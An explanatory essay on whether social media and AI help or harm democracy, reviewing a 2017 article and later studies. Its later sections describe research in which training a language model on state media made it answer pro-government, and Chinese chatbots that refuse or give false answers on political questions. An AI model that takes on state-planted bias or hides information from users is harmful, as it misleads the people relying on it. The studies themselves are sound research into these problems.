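# "From Liberation to Turmoil": social media and democracy as a precedent for AI

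## What the 2017 article argued

Around 2010, many journalists and scholars credited Facebook and Twitter with helping ordinary people stand up to dictators. By 2017 they were writing about Russian bots, fake news, extremists and attacks on democracies through the same websites. In *From Liberation to Turmoil* (2017), Joshua Tucker, Yannis Theocharis, Margaret Roberts and Pablo Barberá tried to explain both the optimism and the alarm with one framework. They argued that the platforms favour neither democrats nor autocrats by nature, and that the effects depend on who uses them and how. The article appeared in the *Journal of Democracy*, the journal of the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation. All four study politics on social media, and two have since written about what AI may do to democracy.

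### From hope to alarm

The phrase "liberation technology" comes from Larry Diamond, a Stanford scholar of democracy and a founding coeditor of the same journal. In *Liberation Technology*, Diamond (2010) applied it to any information or communication technology that can widen political, social or economic freedom. In practice he meant the internet, the mobile phone and services such as Facebook and Twitter, which citizens could use to organize, speak and hold governments to account. In one of his examples, from January 2001, text messages helped bring more than a million Filipinos to a protest site in Manila within four days, and President Joseph Estrada fell from power. In another, from 2003, Chinese internet users took up the case of Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who died after a beating in custody, and the government closed more than 800 detention centers for migrants.

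Iran was the case that caught the world's attention. After the disputed presidential election of June 2009, protesters spread news and calls to demonstrate through Twitter, Facebook and text messages, and people in many countries watched a 37-second video of the death of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan. The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia and Egypt, seemed to confirm the pattern. *Time* magazine chose Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as its Person of the Year for 2010 and "the protester" for 2011.

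Diamond's argument was more careful than his slogan suggested. He called technology "merely a tool, open to both noble and nefarious purposes", and recalled that Victorians had expected the telegraph to bring peace. He reported that the Chinese government was paying a quarter of a million people, called "50-centers" for their low pay per comment, to post favourable comments about it. He still expected digital tools to eventually help bring down the Iranian regime.

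Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and foreign policy, had made a sharper criticism a year earlier. In the fall of 2009, he argued in the magazine *Dissent* that American bloggers had largely invented Iran's "Twitter Revolution." Iran had more than seventy million people and, by one estimate, fewer than twenty thousand Twitter users before the protests. In his account, the opposition candidate's campaign had planned the marches carefully, and would have been foolish to do so on a public website that the secret police could read. Worse, protesters were publishing lists of their friends and contacts, information that regimes had once used torture to get.

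After the 2016 American election, *Time* named Donald Trump its Person of the Year, and he gave his thanks on Twitter. Within months, a special counsel was investigating Russian-linked accounts that had promoted his candidacy.

### Two propositions

Tucker and colleagues define social media as interactive web applications through which users create text, photos and videos, send them instantly across large networks, and make their connections to one another visible. Social media is many-to-many because any user can broadcast, whereas newspapers and television are one-to-many, with a few people broadcasting to everyone else. Strangers can coordinate with each other on social media, and a message can go viral, passing from user to user almost in real time with no editor in between. About two billion people were using social media when Tucker and colleagues wrote the article.

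"From Liberation to Turmoil" first argues that people whose views the mainstream media leave out can use social media to make themselves heard, find others who agree with them, organize protests and back candidates. Its second proposition is that the openness of the platforms is itself a means of censorship. Anyone can post, including a government's hired commentators, and enough of them can drown out a critic whom no official has forbidden to speak.

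"From Liberation to Turmoil" concludes that social media are "neither inherently democratic nor inherently undemocratic". The platforms are a space where political interests, some of them illiberal, fight for influence. This is a form of what can be called the contingency claim, that a technology's political effects depend on its users, institutions and setting. The opposing view, technological determinism, holds that a technology pushes politics in one direction whoever uses it.

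Design still matters under the contingency claim. Both propositions depend mainly on many-to-many communication, and the first implies that it favors outsiders, because cheap broadcasting helps them more than it helps people who already had a television station. However, the technology does not determine who the outsiders are. They are often democrats in a dictatorship, but may be opponents of democracy in a democratic country.

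### Protesters, autocrats and antisystem actors

The authors then tell a story in three stages, under headings that play on the titles of *Star Wars* films.

In the first stage, protesters use social media to solve collective-action problems, which arise when many people would gain from acting together but each runs a risk by acting alone. A lone demonstrator is easier to arrest than one in a vast crowd, so people want to know whether others will come. Social media help them find out and make it easy to contribute. A committed core supplies the messages, and a large number of less committed users pass them along. Research on the Indignados, the Spanish movement against austerity, found that ordinary users were numerous enough that they could give a protest a wide audience even without its most influential accounts.

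"From Liberation to Turmoil" also argues that a movement that can fill a square without a hierarchical organization may lack the organization it needs to keep up pressure on those in power afterwards. One of its main examples of what protesters gained from social media, Iran in 2009, is weaker than it looks. A note cites Morozov for an alternative reading. If he was right that an existing campaign organized the marches, Iran is good evidence that social media can publicize a movement, but not that they can assemble one.

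In the second stage, the autocrats answer. Tucker and colleagues sort their methods with a scheme from Roberts's book *Censored*, then forthcoming, about the Chinese internet:

- **Fear** deters people from speaking. In December 2016, by the count of the Committee to Protect Journalists, 259 journalists were in jail around the world, many of whom had published online.
- **Friction** makes information slow or awkward to reach. China's "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites, is the best-known case; others are internet slowdowns, the removal of single posts and the doctoring of search results.
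- **Flooding** drowns information in other content. A government can have automated accounts, or bots, fill an opposition hashtag with so much propaganda or irrelevant matter that protesters can no longer use it to find each other.

Fear works badly on a mass scale. The internet brought so many people into public debate that jailing them would take a lot of resources, and people who are afraid to talk give their rulers no information and may turn on them. Roberts argues that governments such as China's therefore use fear mainly against journalists and other prominent people, and use the quieter methods on everyone else. Someone who finds a dead link or few search results may never learn that a censor was involved, and so has no reason to look for a way around the censorship. Jails and blocked channels are older than the internet, but flooding on this scale depends on a medium in which anyone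 can publish. Flooding is the clearest example of the second proposition, and the 50-centers Diamond described were already doing something like it in 2010.

The third stage takes place inside democracies. Antisystem actors are groups that reject the basic rules of the political system they live in, here mainly those hostile to liberal democracy. "From Liberation to Turmoil" argues that these groups borrow methods from both the protesters and the autocrats of the earlier stages. They find scattered sympathizers and rely on emotional stories that spread through acquaintances, as the protesters did, and they use trolls (people who post to provoke or harass) and bots to silence opponents or change the subject, as the autocrats did. The terrorist group ISIS, for example, recruited foreign fighters through social media. In February 2017, a month before the Dutch election, the far-right politician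 Geert Wilders tweeted a doctored photograph that placed a rival among Muslim demonstrators calling for Islamic law. Politicians of every party condemned him, he stayed in the news for days, and his party finished second. Twitter then limited messages to 140 characters, which suited a politician who wanted attention but not a debate he might lose.

It is hard to tell from the article how much borrowing took place. The authors write that antisystem movements "may literally be using" the bot networks that autocrats built, and they support this mostly with press reports about Russian interference. Otherwise, they infer that the movements learned from autocrats because their methods are similar. They also mention a different source, the online campaigns of Howard Dean and Barack Obama, which politicians of all kinds studied. A populist party could have learned a good deal from Obama's 2008 campaign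 without looking at an autocrat's methods.

### How much the authors claim

"From Liberation to Turmoil" treats its three-stage sequence as "a hypothesis for testing rather than as a proven fact". It explicitly does not claim that social media can explain the recent rise of populism, only that populists have found the platforms useful. A note on ISIS cites work by Tucker and Alexandra Siegel that found far more content against the group than for it. The article's general claim is that social media helps marginalized groups of every kind, including prodemocratic voices in democracies and antidemocratic voices in autocracies. It describes the Tea Party and Black Lives Matter as movements that social media helped.

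The article is a fourteen-page essay, including notes. It offers a framework and illustrates it with other people's studies, but presents no new data. The authors call the 2016 election highly polarized but do not measure polarization, and they do not estimate whether social media changed the result of that election or any other. The article therefore cannot be cited as proof that Facebook damaged democracy.

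The caveat about marginalized groups makes the framework better at explaining events after they happen than at predicting them, because almost any outcome fits if democrats and antidemocrats can each gain under either kind of regime. The sequence is easier to test because it specifies an order. Some evidence against a tidy order was available before the Arab Spring. Morozov wrote in 2009 that most authoritarian states were already "eagerly exploiting cyberspace", and Diamond described China's paid commentators in 2010, so the first two stages overlapped, at least in China. Later researchers have tested the underlying claims with better data.

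### Germany's law and Russia's copy

Tucker and colleagues think democracies cannot simply fight back with the same tools, even though the tools are available to everyone, because there is an "enduring structural asymmetry" between regimes. An autocrat who dislikes what people are posting can hire trolls, change the law at will or arrest the people posting it. Courts, voters and its own principles make these things much harder for a democratic government. It can still legislate, and democratic leaders were proposing to do so in 2017. After the London Bridge attack of 3 June, the British prime minister, Theresa May, called for closer regulation of the internet. On 30 June the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act.

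*The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019), a study for the Danish legal think tank Justitia, describes the act's terms. The act covered social networks with more than two million registered users. Once someone flagged a post, the company had 24 hours to remove it if it was "manifestly unlawful" and seven days if it was less obviously unlawful. Fines for failure ran up to €50 million. The objection was that companies facing such fines would delete doubtful posts to be safe, and that private firms would decide what is legal without a judge. Tucker and colleagues also worried that a later government could use the same system for repression and surveillance.

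Tucker and colleagues use Russia as an example of how quickly such a law can spread. On 12 July, less than two weeks after the German vote, members of Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia, submitted a bill that would make social networks remove unlawful content within 24 hours of notification. According to The Moscow Times' *United Russia Tries to Fight ‘Fake News’ (In Its Own Way)* (2017), the bill carried fines of up to 50 million rubles, then about $830,000, and its sponsors wrote in an explanatory note that they were following Germany. Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organization, called the bill a copy-and-paste of the German law. The article quotes the organization's complaint that "when leading democracies devise draconian legislation, they provide repressive regimes with ideas."

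"From Liberation to Turmoil" wrongly describes Russia's "almost immediate adoption" of a copy of the German law. Richter (2021), in *Regulation of social media in Russia*, records that the Duma began debating a bill on social networks in 2017 but did not pass one until December 2020, with effect from February 2021. By then it went well beyond the German model. It required large networks to search their own pages for banned material, including "blatant disrespect" for the state and calls to join unauthorized protests, and to refer doubtful cases to the government's media regulator for a decision.

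The slower timeline still supports the article's point about ideas, and perhaps strengthens it. The commentary site Techdirt's *Russia Does A 'Copy/Paste' Of Germany's New 'Hate Speech' Online Censorship Law* (2017) predicted that Russian officials would answer criticism by pointing to Germany. When Putin signed laws against "unreliable information" and disrespect for the authorities in March 2019, Kremlin representatives defended them by pointing to strict rules in Europe. Mchangama and Fiss counted 13 countries, besides the European Union, that had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules within about two years. Nine of them had explicitly cited the German act. Justitia's 2020 update raised the total to 25.

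These counts are better evidence that governments copied the German act than that it influenced them. Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of these governments already censored harshly and might have tightened their laws anyway. In Germany they found no clear sign of a dramatic change in online freedom: in the first half of 2019 YouTube received 304,425 complaints and removed or blocked content in response to fewer than a quarter of them. But Germany had independent courts and constitutional protection for speech, and a government can copy the text of the act without copying those, which is another form of the same asymmetry. Ideas also travelled in the other direction. Diamond had noted in 2010 that China's practice of making internet companies liable for content was "seeping into European legal and regulatory thinking".

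Tucker and colleagues end with more questions than proposals. They suggest that companies be more open about government requests for data or to close accounts, and they ask whether correcting friends who share falsehoods should count as a civic duty. They also doubt that regulators can manage technical tasks such as telling real news from fake, citizens from foreign agents and, last on their list, humans from "evolving forms of artificial intelligence". That phrase appears nowhere else in the article, though they mention that Google was using machine learning to help remove extremist content.

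## Are a technology's political effects contingent?

Tucker and colleagues used the contingency claim to explain events that had already happened. Testing it requires a more exact version. The claim is that whether a technology helps or harms democracy on balance depends not only on the technology but also on who uses it, what they want, how their opponents respond and what institutions surround them. If those conditions change while the technology stays the same, the effect can reverse.

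The claim that a technology's political effects are contingent differs from the view that technology is neutral, which gives users all the credit or blame for what a tool does. A tendency to favor outsiders, whoever they are, comes from the technology itself. Contingent effects can also be large. If social media helps democrats in one country and their enemies in another, its average effect may be close to zero even though both countries have changed a great deal. An effect that depends on conditions can still be predictable, just as doctors can safely prescribe a drug that helps some patients and harms others once they can tell which patients it will help.

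The argument for the claim has four premises:

1. Social media lowers the cost of speaking, finding allies and organizing for many kinds of people at once.
2. Those people have different aims, and some have opposite aims.
3. Rivals adapt. People who lose ground at first learn to use the technology themselves, or to obstruct it.
4. The net effect therefore depends on who uses the technology better, and on the courts, police, press and election rules around them.

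The first premise describes what the technology does in general, and a determinist could accept it. The contingency comes from the other three. The fourth has a weakness, because "who uses it better" explains nothing if we can only tell who used it better by seeing who won. Institutions are more useful because anyone can observe them in advance. Tucker and colleagues quote Diamond's 2010 view that "political organization and strategy" would help decide the contest between democrats and autocrats, along with "deep-rooted normative, social, and economic forces".

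### One Russian network, several effects

It is hard to show that social media causes protests, because cities with many users may be younger, richer or more political than others and might have protested anyway. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, addressed this problem using the early history of VK, the Russian counterpart of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. Its first users were mostly his fellow students, who drew in friends and relatives in their home towns. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's five-year cohort therefore had more VK users in 2011, but the number of students they sent several years earlier or later made no such difference. This allowed the economists to use the size of Durov's cohort from each city as an instrument,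 a source of nearly random variation in how far VK had spread.

In December 2011, fraud in Russia's parliamentary election set off an unexpected wave of protests. Comparing 625 cities, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that 10% more VK users raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points, and the number of protesters by 19%. The spread of VK did not predict where people had protested in 1987–1992, 1997–2002 or 2005, before the network existed, which makes it less likely that VK had caught on in places already prone to protest.

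The evidence suggests that VK had this effect by helping people who already opposed the government to act together, rather than by turning people against it. Where VK had spread further, the government's side did better in the elections of 2008, 2011 and 2012, and in a survey taken weeks before the 2011 vote, residents were less likely to say they would join a protest. The effect on protests was larger in big cities, where strangers need more coordination. In those cities, it was weaker where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud widely on both. VK thus helped the opposition organize protests and, if anything, helped the ruling party win votes. This fits the first two premises well and counts against the view that social media works for one side.

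The numbers are less secure than they were in 2020. *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* (2023) reports that the economists had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. The error affected two control variables, each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the two distances were almost perfectly correlated, and the link between student numbers and VK users nearly vanished. Its F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength that researchers usually want above 10, fell from about 11 to 0.7.

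Enikolopov and colleagues blame the difficulty of separating two variables that move together in a regression. They show that the link returns if they keep only one of the distances or add random noise to one of them. Neither check is conclusive, because both discard information about whether a city is closer to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow, and this relative distance could be a real reason for a city to send students to Saint Petersburg and take up VK early. Their preferred solution is better because it keeps both distances, measured by road instead of in a straight line, and it gives a stronger link than the original article had. The direct relationship between Durov's cohort and the protests also changed little after the correction. It is reasonable to believe that VK increased protest, and to treat the 4.6 points and the 19% as rough estimates.

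Two of the three economists also worked on *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019), which examines a more harmful form of collective action, ethnic hate crime. The study uses the same instrument, so it shares any weakness the instrument has. Its hate crime data come from records that the Russian organization SOVA collected from 2007 to 2015. The researchers measured each city's existing nationalism by its 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. In the cities where Rodina had done best, 10% more VK users meant 21.7% more hate crimes, but VK had no effect where Rodina had minimal support. The result was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which again points to coordination.

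Bursztyn and colleagues also found signs of persuasion. In 2018 they surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities using a list experiment. Respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, and a random group's list included the sensitive statement "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." A 10% increase in VK users raised the share who agreed with that statement by 9.5%. When the researchers asked people about it directly, they found no significant effect. They explain the difference by arguing that VK made more people xenophobic and also made them more careful about admitting it.

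The hate-crime result is the best evidence for the contingency claim, because the platform, the country and the method are the same and only the local politics differ. It also shows that a contingent effect can be predictable. Rodina's election results were public three years before VK existed, and someone who knew them could have made a good guess about where the network would do most harm, though nobody is known to have done so at the time.

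There is less evidence for the third premise, that rivals adapt. In a later summary, also titled *Social media and protest participation* (2023), Enikolopov and colleagues warn that the 2011 protests surprised the Russian government, and that a government that knows what social media can do may censor posts about collective action or manipulate what people see. Russia's later rule against online calls to unauthorized protests targets the mechanism the VK study identified. But nobody has repeated the VK estimate for a later wave of protests, so it is unclear how much of the effect the government removed.

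### Leaving Facebook in America and in Bosnia

Another way to test dependence on setting is to pay people in different countries to stop using the same platform. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow ran the American experiment for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). From about 1,700 Facebook users, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left knew less about the news, and their views on political issues were less polarized by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect. Their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. In a later experiment around the 2020 election, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

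*Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (2021), by Nejla Asimovic, Jonathan Nagler, Richard Bonneau and Tucker, reports a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Participants left Facebook for one week in July 2019, around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide, when posts about ethnicity might be expected to be most bitter. People who left had a lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, although the researchers had predicted that leaving would improve attitudes. The effect seemed to occur mainly in places where almost everyone belonged to the same ethnic group. Plausibly, people there had little contact with other groups except on Facebook.

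Leaving Facebook made Americans somewhat less divided and Bosnians somewhat more divided, as one would expect if the technology's political effects are contingent. But the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The American one lasted four weeks and measured opinions about policy, while the Bosnian one lasted one week and measured feelings about ethnic groups. The Bosnian finding about mixed and unmixed towns is better evidence because it comes from within one experiment, though the researchers call it suggestive. In both countries, people who left Facebook knew less about current events.

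Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig reviewed 496 articles in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023), the best source on the overall pattern. They found that digital media use tends to go with more political participation and more consumption of information, often in autocracies and emerging democracies. It also tends to go with lower political trust and more populism and polarization, and these links were more pronounced in established democracies.

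This closely resembles the 2017 framework, in which social media helps democrats under dictators and helps their opponents in democracies. The resemblance calls for caution because most of the 496 articles report correlations, and because researchers may look for different things in different places. Someone studying Egypt is likely to ask about protest, while someone studying Ohio is likely to ask about polarization. The pattern also fits a rival explanation, in which social media weakens whatever political order it enters. That would be good under a dictator and bad in a democracy, but the technology would have the same effect in both, so a determinist could cite it as support. VK counts against this explanation, at least in Russia, because the network raised the government's vote.

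### Does the design take sides?

Tucker and colleagues see social media as a space in which political interests compete. All four premises describe users competing with one another and leave out the company that owns the space, sets its rules and decides what each user sees. The 2017 article does mention "algorithmic features" that reward clickbait and emotional messages, but only in passing, as something that helps antisystem actors.

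The political theorist Langdon Winner made the classic argument that design matters. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes two ways a technology can be political. In the first, a particular design settles a dispute in someone's favor, whether or not anyone intended it to. One of his examples is the mechanical tomato harvester developed at the University of California. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. In the second, a technology requires, or at least strongly favors, a certain kind of political order. His clearest case is the atomic bomb, because no society can safely keep one without a strict chain of command.

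Only Winner's first kind of politics is compatible with contingency. A cheaper harvester, for example, would have had different results. If social media were of the second kind, like the atom bomb, it would push every society in the same direction, and better users or laws could only slow the change.

Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, comes close to saying this about current platforms. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019), he argues that they make money by watching people to sell advertising, that they are built to be addictive so that they can watch people more, and that algorithms designed to hold attention also spread the confusion and prejudice that authoritarians rely on. On this account, it matters little which side is more skillful, because sensational content and the people willing to produce it have an advantage from the start.

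The best test of whether a feed can shift political opinion comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to one of two feeds for about seven weeks. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In the default feed, an algorithm reordered those posts and added others. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

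Turning it on moved people to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime;
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

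Neither their party loyalty nor their hostility to the other party changed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political attitude.

To find the reason, the researchers compared the posts in the two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organizations were 58% less likely to appear, and posts from political activists 27% more likely. People who got the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. This may explain why turning it off has no effect, since users keep following the accounts it led them to. It may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which academics carried out with the platforms' owner, Meta, during the 2020 election, found no political effect. That study switched people to a chronological feed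 after they had already used the algorithm for years.

Gauthier and colleagues caution that their finding has limits. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. They were somewhat older and better educated than the other participants, and may have differed in ways that surveys don't record. The effect also seems to have depended on users' politics, with opinions changing mainly among Republicans and independents and little among Democrats, although the sample was too small to be sure.

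Elon Musk's purchase of the company the previous year may explain the tilt, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the algorithm already favored right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, and an algorithm that promotes popular posts might lean to one side without anyone intending it. That explanation would be closer to Deibert's account, or to Winner's harvester, than one based on the owner's politics. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

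The design objection has less support from research on other platforms. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of YouTube's recommendations and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people ever more of what they already believe. A system can still favor one side without creating filter bubbles, but these findings make it harder to argue that every commercial algorithm distorts politics in the same way.

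### Adding control of the design

The simplest repair is to add that a platform's effects also depend on who controls its design and what they design it for. Another experiment that Gauthier and colleagues describe supports this directly. Independent researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in people's X feeds. This changed how users felt about the opposing party, which X's own algorithm had not done. The Loop's *The democratic purpose of social media* similarly argues that how far platforms serve democratic uses depends on "their design and governance", which public regulation can influence.

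With this addition, the contingency claim can account for Winner's first kind of politics and the X experiment. It also provides a partial answer to the strong reading of Deibert. Facebook sold advertising in the same way in the United States and Bosnia, but leaving it had different effects in the two countries, so the business model alone does not determine the direction of the effects. The answer is partial because neither experiment measured the confusion and loss of accountability that worry Deibert most. He could also reply that control of the design varies less than it seems to. If every large platform depends on advertising, a new owner will face the same incentives as the last one, and the effects will be much the same in practice even though they are contingent in principle.

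The claim that a technology's political effects depend on conditions becomes harder to test as more conditions are added. Each one provides another way to explain a result after the fact, and with enough of them no result could count against the claim. To keep it testable, researchers have to specify the conditions beforehand, as the hate-crime study did with the 2003 vote. Repeatedly finding the same political effect among different users, in different countries and under different designs would then be evidence against the claim. So far, the effects that look most general are modest, such as easier coordination and better knowledge of the news, and neither is specific to one political side.

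Control of the design also differs in kind from the other conditions. The third premise assumes that a group that falls behind can see and copy what its rivals do, as autocrats copied protesters. Users cannot copy a ranking system they cannot see, and one change to it affects all of them at once. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a platform can change its algorithm at any time, even during an experiment, without the researchers knowing.

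## Applying the argument to AI

In 2026 a dispute started over whether AI would free people or help their rulers, as one had earlier over social media. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could make dictatorships extremely hard to overthrow. In April the *Wall Street Journal* published the opposite forecast, an essay by the AI researcher Cameron Berg titled "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism".

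Amodei argues that today's dictators are limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He thinks much more powerful AI could remove this limit. Armed drones could do the work of soldiers. A system that read everyone's communications could list all the people who disagree with the government, even those who had never said so. A personal AI agent could use years of information about someone to shape their opinions. He worries that such uses "structurally tend to favor autocracies". He answers the objection that people would find countermeasures by saying that only comparably powerful AI could provide them, and that people living under a dictatorship would not have it. If he is right, the third premise of the contingency claim, that rivals adapt, does not hold.

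Berg wrote about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. In the passage that appears in Genetic Literacy Project's *Digital freedom* (2026), he argues that China's Great Firewall worked because censors could control channels of information such as websites, search engines and social media. He thinks conversations with chatbots escape the censors because they are private. Rosen (2026), in *Our AI Race with China*, quotes Berg's hope that American models inside China would be "a personal tutor in open inquiry for every user". R Street's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* endorses Berg's essay and adds that a model trained to avoid forbidden subjects becomes less trustworthy on others.

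The weak point in Berg's argument is that it calls conversations with a chatbot private. Other users can't see them, but the company that runs the chatbot can, and a government can regulate that company. China has also blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, so most people there can't easily reach the American tutor. His argument works better for models that people can download and run themselves.

In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Rory Truex put both forecasts to Roberts, who co-wrote the 2017 article, and to Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar who has long studied Chinese censorship with her. They accepted neither. Roberts said that people had made Berg's argument about social media, and that "what we learned, I think, was it was both." She said that which side social media helped depended partly on "who was using it better". That is easiest to judge after one side has won. She expects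 the same cat-and-mouse game with AI.

Pan was more cautious. She thought social media helped people coordinate but did not bring democracy, and that its deeper effect was to make publishing cheap and split audiences. AI is now pushing the cost of producing information toward zero. She did not know who would gain, because people's attention is still limited.

Tucker, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, has edited a volume on AI and politics with Nathaniel Persily for the American Political Science Association, with contributions from more than 60 scholars. It is due out in January 2027. Its central argument applies the contingency claim to AI, holding that the technology's political impact depends on regulation, institutions and political choices as well as on its capabilities. AI could still favor one side under this argument. The volume's introduction, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics,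 and Political Science* (2026), lists the power of a small number of AI companies among the recurring themes.

When the argument is this general, neither side can show the other to be wrong. It is easier to ask separately what AI has done to fear, to friction and to flooding.

### Flooding the training data

A government that floods the internet with praise for itself may influence LLMs as well as human readers. Much of the text that LLMs are trained on comes from the web, so the praise may change what a chatbot tells people who never read any of it.

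*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents evidence that this is already happening. Roberts and Tucker are among its seven authors. The article combines six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public set of training text scraped from the web. They compared five-word sequences in its Chinese-language documents with state-scripted news and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party app. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched, which is about 41 times the amount of text from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, so a good deal of the Chinese-language text a model is trained on about these subjects can come from state media.

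AI companies might remove such text before training, and most do not publish their training data. In the second study, the researchers therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from the general Chinese web, so their training data probably included the state media phrases.

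The third study is the only one in which the researchers changed the training data themselves. They further trained Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify), on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state media and then ordinary Chinese web text, so the Chinese language alone cannot explain the change. The original model described China as an autocratic country, but after the extra training it answered the same question with "China is a democratic country."

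If commercial models had learned from similar material, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Two audits tested this. In one comparison, nine people judged pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favorable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was close to the 50% expected by chance. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with questions real users had asked chatbots.

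The last study covers 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their national language, so one government can influence much of what people write in that language. Models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English where the media were less free, but the language made little difference where the media were free.

None of the six studies settles the matter alone, as the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Text that a model has seen recently influences it more, so the same 6,400 articles would probably have less effect if a company mixed them into its ordinary training data. The 37-country comparison is a correlation, and people who live under a controlled press may write favorably about their government for other reasons, including sincere approval. But state influence on the training data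 is the simplest single explanation for the experiment's results, the memorized phrases and the pattern across countries.

The researchers have no evidence that governments intended past propaganda to influence AI models. China wrote its propaganda for Chinese readers, and it entered the models' training data incidentally. They expect governments to try to influence models deliberately in future, and Roberts told Truex that Russia was already putting up websites so that AI companies would collect them. She also thinks the paid commentators Diamond described in 2010 may matter in a new way because their posts become training data.

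The article spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared in May 2026, the companies had essentially retired the models it studied. The team reran the analyses on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic and added DeepSeek and Grok. The findings held despite two or more years of rapid improvement in the models, including for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

### Chatbots that refuse

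Friction is easier to create, since a government only has to tell companies what their chatbots may not discuss. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how China does this. As with social media, the government sets the standard and leaves the censoring to the companies. Under rules that took effect on 15 August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The internet regulator counted 238 services that did so in 2024, and its staff test how models answer sensitive questions.

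To measure the result, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from human rights reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

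Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false and, like doctored search results, gave users no sign that anything was missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models, though two of the Chinese models were about as accurate as the American ones.

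Chinese models might refuse more often simply because they learned from censored text, an effect that Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. Pan and Xu found two reasons to think that the regulations matter too. Switching from English to Chinese changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from an American to a Chinese model. The gap between Chinese and American models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which came out before the regulations took effect, refused least among the Chinese models, but its academic origins could also explain this. Pan and Xu say that their study is observational and does not prove that the regulations caused the refusals.

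*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Chinese models had a larger gap between political and non-political refusals than American models, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Chinese models' refusals did reflect China's domestic political context, which fits Pan and Xu's account. It is reasonable to conclude that several major Chinese chatbots censor politics, but Chinese models may not all do so to the same degree.

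GPT-3.5 shows that friction and flooding are separate problems. It refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, yet annotators in the *Nature* study found its Chinese answers more favorable to Beijing. Although China's rules for chatbots did not apply to it, it had learned from web text written partly by China's government.

The censorship can also be clumsy. Pan once asked DeepSeek, on behalf of relatives, about visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, who is praised in a nearby inscription, the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times.

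### Surveillance and false alarms

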